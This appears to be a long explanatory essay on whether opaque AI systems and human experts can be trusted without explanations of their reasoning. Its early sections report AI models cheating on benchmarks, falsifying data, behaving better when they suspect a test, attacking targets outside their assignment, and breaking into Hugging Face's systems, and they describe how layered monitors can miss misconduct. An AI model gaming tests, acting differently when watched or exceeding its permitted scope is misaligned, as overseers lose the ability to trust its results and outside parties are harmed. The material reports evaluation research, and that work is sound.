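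Apollo's figures for GPT-6 Astra are higher still. OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness.

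Models also sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. Exame reports that in November OpenAI studied six models and found that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions it examined with Codex, its coding agent. The difference between those rates distorts test results. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real sessions, and breaks rules only when it suspects nothing, in 1% of those cases. It would break rules in 0.3% of tests and 0.9% of real sessions, so the tests would understate its rate of rule-breaking by a factor of three.

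One remedy is to make tests look more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had both Astra and Sol produce a new final turn for each. A monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, so awareness of being tested might have explained the improvement. But Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Openly stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference. Leaving out those tasks can't remove cases in which a model suspects a test without writing so, and such cases may become more common as models write less.

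Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in 60 of 499 it attacked targets outside the assignment. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, these results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is so, and notes that other models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

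### Chasing the score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a score, and the agent may find ways to get the score without doing the intended task, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Researchers call this reward gaming. It can make a system's capability hard to judge, and its safety even harder.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those runs are excluded. Only the first figure puts tasks of this length beyond the model's 50%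 limit. It is also the closest to what a user would get, though it may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure cheating directly. Each task combines an assignment that calls for honest work with a planted clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image file also contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

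Across ten categories, the average rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. One category, agreeing with the user's opinions, measures how far the agent's estimates shift rather than how often it cheats. The table shows the percentages for six of the agents in four of the categories.

| Agent | Overall | Maths research | Creative writing | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
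| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 15 |

A model's clean record in one kind of work did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but always cheated at creative writing. Results also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with Meta's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative, so a model's test results in one product may not apply to the same model in another.

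Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated at least as often as the others, so evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour and can't account for the high cheating rates. Stated intentions didn't always predict behaviour either. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

The word "cheating" is open to objection, because many of the prompts don't forbid the shortcut and an agent could misjudge what the user wants. Phan and colleagues reply that people judge plagiarism by unstated expectations too, and that an explicit ban would hint to the agent that it was being tested. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar instruction could reduce cheating a lot but didn't reliably prevent it. They also acknowledge that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

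Astra did better in OpenAI's own test, which placed an unauthorised target alongside very hard cybersecurity problems. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Yet Astra averaged 47% on CheatBench. Both results can be right, because training that discourages attacks on computer systems may do less to stop an agent from reading a rival's essay. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

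Reward gaming can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents pursued a result on a cybersecurity test in a way its designers hadn't foreseen, by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI later identified reward gaming as a contributing factor in the break-in.

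### Can interpretability fill the gap?

If a model's stated reasoning and its behaviour in tests can both mislead, that is a reason to examine its internals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that developers urgently needed interpretability as a safeguard. The usual argument is that a deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking the internal processes that produced its words would be much harder.

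Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In 2025 he argued that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive models either. He agrees that behaviour is weak evidence, since models can recognise tests, but thinks people demand a rigour from behavioural tests that interpretability can't supply. Networks represent more concepts than they have separate activations for, so the concepts overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and the best tools for separating the concepts still make errors. A researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or it is in the part the tools failed to explain, which can be large. Anthropic's team said the method behind the addition result gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

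Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any method can make anyone that sure of a complicated property of a complicated system in unpredictable situations. This is a forecast about research, and he is less confident in it if AI systems come to do much of the interpretability work. Leela's forgotten puzzles support part of his case, since a detector could likewise find a process that really occurs inside a language model but doesn't determine what the model does.

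Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one signal among several. Suppose a monitor that reads actions misses 20% of misconduct and one that reads internal activity misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

If the second monitor fails wherever the first one does, the pair still misses 20%, so the second monitor is most useful if it fails for different reasons. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity has a good chance of doing so, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. If both monitors are language models from the same family, they are less likely to fail for different reasons.

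Researchers can also use a model's internals to improve a behavioural test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that accompanied Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, then repeated the tests. The model misbehaved more in some of them, which suggests that awareness of being tested had been improving its results. It still generally did better than earlier models. Suppressing activity can have side effects, so the results don't show exactly how the model would behave if it were unaware of being tested.

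In 2026 the alignment section of OpenAI's card for Astra relied mostly on behaviour and chains of thought. The card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company is investigating, and describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that already uses activations. Probes, similar in principle to those in the AlphaZero study, first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

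In a hypothetical example, a company uses a probe as the first layer of checks on a million sessions, 100 of which involve serious misconduct. The probe catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, so it passes on about 10,100 sessions. The probe takes little compute to run on all million sessions, and reviewer models can check the ones it flags. But if the later layers look only at flagged sessions, they will miss the other ten cases.

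OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it designed the safeguards. A separate incident during training in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, because the reviewer models could also see what the agents did. Engineers usually train a probe on examples of what it should detect, so it may miss a kind of misconduct nobody has seen or thought to simulate.

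## Human experts who cannot state their reasons

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they usually infer a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, and their answer is right only if that reason happens to be the real one.

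### Four identical pairs of stockings

In an experiment reported by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why it did, but suggested that shoppers are used to looking around before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

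In another experiment, Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people know more about their own judgements than an outsider could guess. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. Some versions of the file left out certain details, such as her good looks, her excellent academic record, or a cup of coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much such details would affect a reader.

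The researchers could calculate each detail's real effect by comparing the average ratings for different versions. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
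| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where common sense gives the right answer, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

The study had many critics. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasoning. The original comparison used group averages, which can hide what individuals know about their own reactions.

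The stocking result is open to other interpretations. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A shopper who said the last pair felt smoother may also have been describing a real impression accurately, without knowing that the order had produced it. The researchers deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and asked for reasons only after the judgement. Other psychologists have defended the reports people give while still working on a problem.

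These experiments give good evidence that a sincere explanation can be wrong without the speaker noticing, but they don't show that people never know the reasons for their judgments.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking experiment, people at least explained a choice they had made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, and sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that these explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. The researchers called this choice blindness.

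The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked them to try their choice again and explain it. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to The Psychologist, people who had more reason to care about the choice did no better.

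Later work has replicated the finding but made it look less dramatic. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of face swaps at the time. The rate is higher when researchers also count swaps noticed later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants who had to identify someone detected 18.9% of 238 swaps immediately and 60.9% in total, mostly in retrospect.

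Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* concluded from participants' pupil measurements and behaviour that many of them aren't blind to the swap. Johansson had told The Psychologist that interviews after the original experiment ruled this out. The newer evidence suggests that the early figures overstated how many people were fooled, though some probably were. The explanations those people gave couldn't be accurate, because they hadn't made the choice they were explaining.

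None of these people was using a skill they had spent years learning. The experiments show that people can give reasons when asked, whether or not they know the real ones, so an expert's fluent explanation is weak evidence that the expert understands their own method. The experiments don't show that the expert's judgement is poor.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't explain. Nisbett and Wilson quote his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can hear that a friend on the phone is tired, but few could say exactly which features of the voice they are responding to.

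Professional skill can be tacit too. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about individual cases and compiled a list of warning signs. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and the researchers turned it into a training programme.

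The nurses therefore didn't need to be able to describe their skill to have it, though other people could work out part of the description. Kahneman and Klein adopt an explanation from Herbert Simon, who studied chess players and thought that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer without the reason for it.

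### Chick sexing

Chick sexing is the standard example of tacit knowledge. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but cockerels don't grow their distinctive combs until about a month after hatching. In the 1920s Japanese researchers found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right.

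The popular account of chicken sexing is partly true. It says that sexers have no idea what they are looking at, and that trainees learn only by having an expert tell them "right" or "wrong" until they acquire the skill. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they often don't know how they decide. It quotes one sexer's remark, which The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

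Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the skill can be put into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. They found a simple difference: the bead bulges outward in males and is flat or pointed in females. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they knew at least roughly what they were looking for.

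The researchers then tested this rule on students and academics with no experience of chicks, who at first judged 60.5% of the 18 pictures correctly. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and got 84% right on a second try. The other half tried again without the sheet and didn't improve. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

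The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests the rule captures much of what the professionals use, although the figure is rough because there were only five professionals.

But a minute's reading doesn't replace years of training. Most of the pictures showed rare and difficult types, and some were misleading because of how they were reproduced. A sexer with a live chick can press gently to see how the bead moves. If the pictures had shown each type as often as it occurs in real flocks, the professionals would have scored about 84% and the instructed novices about 90%. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could match professionals at a hatchery, where the work also demands skilled hands.

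The legend is closest to the truth for rare birds. The sexers estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent much of that time learning unusual "types". One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers match these birds to remembered examples, because the simple rule doesn't work on them.

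Sexers got frequent feedback during this practice, and mistakes could be expensive. Experts checked trainees' birds, and sexers sometimes settled a disagreement by cutting a chick open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correctly sexed chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 95% accuracy, a sexer would earn 95 cents on 100 chicks but owe $1.75 in penalties, for a net loss of 80 cents. At 99.4%, the sexer would net about 78 cents.

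### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein came to this question from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but ended up agreeing that it deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen.
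- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The expert doesn't have to know what the cues are, and the environment doesn't have to be certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets pay off over time. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

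An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate. He and Klein explain that people feel confident when the information they have fits together well, even if there is little of it and it is unreliable. An intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a misleading rule of thumb.

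Firefighters usually meet both conditions. A burning building gives physical signs before it collapses, and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked. Klein and his colleagues expected commanders to compare two plans, but found that they usually thought of only one. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, changed it if they saw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't fix the first. This works if experience makes the first plan a good one. A commander with years of experience fighting house fires may still be unprepared for a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding around the building's structure has hidden damage.

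Stock picking fails the regularity condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Feedback adds to the problem because it rewards luck. If 1,000 fund managers each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row, and their records would seem to justify their confidence. Kahneman and Klein point out that a financial analyst may still be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially, which is a different skill from judging whether its shares are underpriced.

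Radiologists fall somewhere in between. Tumours and fractures have a fairly stable relation to what appears on a scan, so radiologists can learn to recognise them, but the feedback they get is uneven. If a radiologist sends a patient for a biopsy, the result may come back within weeks. If the radiologist misses a small cancer, another hospital may find it a year later, and the radiologist may never hear about it. There is therefore more reason to trust a radiologist who regularly learns the outcomes of past cases, including those they cleared, than one who doesn't.

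Quick feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who could apparently tell which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between. The patients he suspected fell ill because he was infecting them, yet he would have passed any test that only counted correct predictions.

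### Experts and simple formulas

Even an expert who has learned something real may use it less well than a simple formula would. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this possibility in a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies. Most of them compared clinical psychologists' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on matters such as success at college or whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the psychologists had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

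Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call these two methods clinical and mechanical prediction. They differ in how they combine information. In an example from Aegisdottir (2006), a psychologist who has the impression that a client may be suicidal is making a clinical prediction. To make a mechanical prediction, someone enters facts about the client into an equation or table, which always gives the same answer for the same facts.

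The largest comparison is Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis from 2000. According to Kahneman and Klein, it covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 |
| No clear difference | 65 |
| Expert more accurate | 8 |

On average the formulas were modestly more accurate, by about 10%, and in nearly half the studies there was no clear difference. But the experts were rarely more accurate, and a formula is usually cheaper than an expert's time.

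One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 clinicians used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgements:

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

The x's are the patient's scores on 11 scales, the w's are the weights the clinician seemed to give them, and e is the part of the clinician's judgment that the weighted scores don't explain. Goldberg then dropped e and used the rest of the formula to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. All its information about mental illness came from that clinician, so its advantage must have come from dropping e. Most of e was apparently noise, such as the effect of tiredness or of the previous case.

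Consistent with this result, Kuncel (2013) summarises the earlier reviews as showing that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. It may therefore be sensible for a clinician to observe the patient and for a formula to weigh the observations.

Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage in these studies mainly to consistency, not to incompetence among the experts. Most of the tasks had only weak cues, so the formulas were often wrong too, but they used those cues the same way every time. Where a strong and simple cue exists, people with good feedback usually find it. Formulas can also outperform people on very predictable tasks, because people's attention sometimes lapses. Building a formula requires a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and some assurance that conditions won't change.

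### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his age, profession and habits. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, perhaps because nobody in the data had one.

In Goldberg's equation, the broken leg is part of e. Dropping e removes the clinician's noise, but also anything true that only the clinician has noticed. Whether dropping it helps on balance depends on how often the clinician is right to depart from the formula.

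To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80% of ordinary cases. In 1% of cases there is a broken leg, and the formula is always wrong. Overall it is right 79.2% of the time. An expert who overrules it only for real broken legs raises that to 80.2%. Another expert catches all the real ones but also sees imaginary ones in a further 9% of cases, and overrules the formula there too. Accuracy then falls to

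0.90 × 80% + 0.01 × 100% + 0.09 × 20% = 74.8%

Overruling a yes-or-no formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the expert steps in. A broken leg easily meets that standard because anyone can confirm it and its effect is nearly certain, but a feeling that a patient is somehow different may not. In the studies Meehl reviewed, the psychologists had information that the formulas lacked and still did worse, so either real exceptions were rare or the psychologists too often saw exceptions that weren't there.

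### Experts in unfamiliar situations

A broken leg is an unusual fact in an otherwise familiar situation. If the whole situation is unfamiliar, an expert may lose much of their advantage. In classic memory experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

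Chase and Simon estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and random positions contain few of them. Later experiments found that masters still have a small advantage in recalling random positions. These tests measured memory, which is only one part of playing well. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, the first two official world champions were Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura, who were already among the best at ordinary chess. They could not use their memorised openings, but they could still calculate, and familiar patterns reappear as the game goes on.

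Kahneman and Klein believe that experts in most professions are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar, which they call fractionated expertise. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists test pilots and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers and court judges among those who perform poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the money a firm is owed but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

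An expert who recognises an unfamiliar case can slow down or ask for help. Klein considers this part of real expertise. Some doctors, for example, are good at noticing that a patient's symptoms fit no illness they know, and he has found that engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their field. Kahneman is more interested in professionals who don't notice the limits of their expertise, such as intelligence analysts who get good feedback on short-term judgements and then make long-term ones with the same confidence. Both agree that people are better at noticing something odd in a situation than at telling which of their own intuitions are faulty.

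That makes it risky to rely on experts to report their own limits, but other people can check much of what matters. A hatchery could count a chick sexer's mistakes once the birds had grown, without knowing how the sexer recognised a difficult chick. Those counts were a guide to later accuracy because the chicks were much the same from day to day. The nurses' warnings about infection deserved attention before anyone had worked out the signs, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. A stock picker may offer far better explanations than the sexers or the nurses, but those explanations are no reason to trust the next pick.

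## Arguments over whether performance is enough

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked on Twitter whether people would want an AI surgeon to be illegal if it cured 90% of cancer patients but couldn't explain how it worked, while a human surgeon cured 80%. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on the exchange, quotes a reply by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who wanted to talk about the 10% the AI wouldn't cure. She suggested that the AI might have learned mostly from white men and might do consistently worse for Black people and women.

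An invented example shows that she could be right even if the 90% is accurate. Suppose 80% of patients belong to a group that the AI cures 95% of the time, and the rest to a group that it cures 70% of the time:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%

If the human cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human. Sending each group to the surgeon who cures more of its patients would cure 92% overall. People can discover this without an explanation of the AI, but only if they think to record results separately for the two groups.

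The essay adds that the best choice depends on whether the two surgeons fail on the same patients. If the AI fails only on very severe tumours that the human also fails to cure, every patient should choose the AI. But if the AI fails on unusual tumours and the human on small ones, and these failures are independent, both would fail on only 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of patients. A hospital that perfectly matched patients to surgeons could then cure 98%.

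Hinton's question assumes the cure rates are known. That's reasonable for rates like these, since a trial with about 200 patients per surgeon would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Test results are much weaker evidence about failures that must be extremely rare, such as those in aircraft.

### The case for relying on results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a standard that medicine often doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

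London contrasts this with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to calculate how much weight a bridge can hold. Where that knowledge is incomplete, he thinks careful testing matters more than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence that it brings other benefits.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, by Joshua Hatherley and colleagues, argues that a less accurate model that people understand could lead to better health, because a model helps patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output. As an invented example, suppose doctors are right 80% of the time when they ignore a model. If an opaque model is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only 70% of cases, they are right in 90.5% of cases overall. If an interpretable model is right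 92% of the time and doctors follow it in 95% of cases, they are right in 91.4%.

This could happen, but the example depends on people following readable models more closely, and in the apartment-pricing experiments they didn't. The objection also isn't really a reason to prefer explanations over results. A trial like the Swedish one in breast screening measures what doctors achieve with the software, which is the result Hatherley and colleagues care about.

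The comparison with drugs has a different weakness, which is that a developer may replace a model with an update, while a lithium tablet will contain the same substance next year. Some language models can also apparently detect that they're in a trial, which a tablet can't do.

A second defence comes from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies a version called computational reliabilism to medicine. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque program's output if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. This evidence can include checks of the software, tests of how stable its outputs are, its track record, and expert judgement.

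Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data suggest that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next one, at least as a close approximation.

Believing an output doesn't always justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma think even a reliable algorithm's output is rarely a sufficient reason to diagnose or treat someone, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper. A doctor still has to interpret the output in light of the patient's situation.

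Reliabilists also have to specify which cases the reliability covers. The weather networks that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones were reliable for weather in general but not for Category 5 storms, and a forecast for such a storm falls into both groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and for opaque systems it is much the same problem as distribution shift.

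### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim. He argues that being able to run an opaque model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it. His argument starts with a "contract", which specifies what someone trusts the model to do, on what data, and what counts as success. The degree of trust is then a probability:

P(the model meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

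Shen distinguishes four levels of access. At level 0, people don't know that the model exists. At level 1 they know about it but have little ability to run it, at level 2 they can run it whenever they like, and at level 3 they can also understand its internals. Someone at level 2 can try any task on any data, and so can measure whether the model meets the contract. He argues that reading the internals isn't enough for a complicated program, which is why engineers also test code. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

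The argument is valid, but being able to try any input does not mean being able to try them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Testers therefore have to choose which inputs to try, and choosing well depends on having some idea of what might go wrong.

Shen concedes much of this. He accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that when people can't get data from the conditions in which a model will be used, they have to infer its behaviour from other evidence. He also gives an example of how an explanation can help. Researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows that can predict, without testing it on thousands of pictures, that it will probably identify chocolate sauce in a picture of a clean spoon.

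Few patients are in the position his standard describes, either. A patient can't try the AI surgeon on other people first, so they depend on tests by the hospital and the manufacturer. Shen treats trust in those organisations as a separate and often harder problem.

### The case for explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice that Hinton offered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

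- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

A judge can decide whether these rules are fair, and a defendant can check that the court has counted the offences correctly.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and others, claims that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This claim covers the whole process of working with data, including the mistakes that people notice and fix because they can read the model. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them may well be simple. D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification supports the premise that many different models can fit about equally well, but it doesn't show that any of them is readable.

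Her case is strongest when the inputs are already named facts, such as a criminal record. The evidence is less settled for images. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) predicts that readable models could choose embryos with no important loss of accuracy, and cites successful readable networks for ordinary photographs. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box?*, says that developers can build interpretability into even the largest networks. But nobody has written a readable program that plays Go as well as KataGo. There's little reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is equally accurate, but people still have to answer Hinton's question when the readable one is less accurate.

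Sometimes people can't test whether a superhuman strategy works. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, consider such strategies for problems like business competition. A company can't try a ten-year plan a thousand times, its competitors adapt, and a good decision may look bad for years. Andrulis and colleagues therefore want systems to give experts usable information, such as forecasts of a strategy's consequences, comparisons with alternatives, and warnings that a simulation may not fit the situation. They doubt that a simplified copy of the system would be enough, because simplifying it would probably remove whatever made the strategy superhuman.

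If nobody can test the strategy, though, the explanation may be just as hard to test, and the breast cancer surgeons had an explanation too. But an explanation can divide one untestable claim into smaller ones, some of which may be testable. A company can't find out in advance whether its ten-year plan will work, but it may be able to check whether rivals match price cuts within a month. Andrulis and colleagues offer no experiments, so it's unclear whether their proposal would help anyone judge a superhuman plan.

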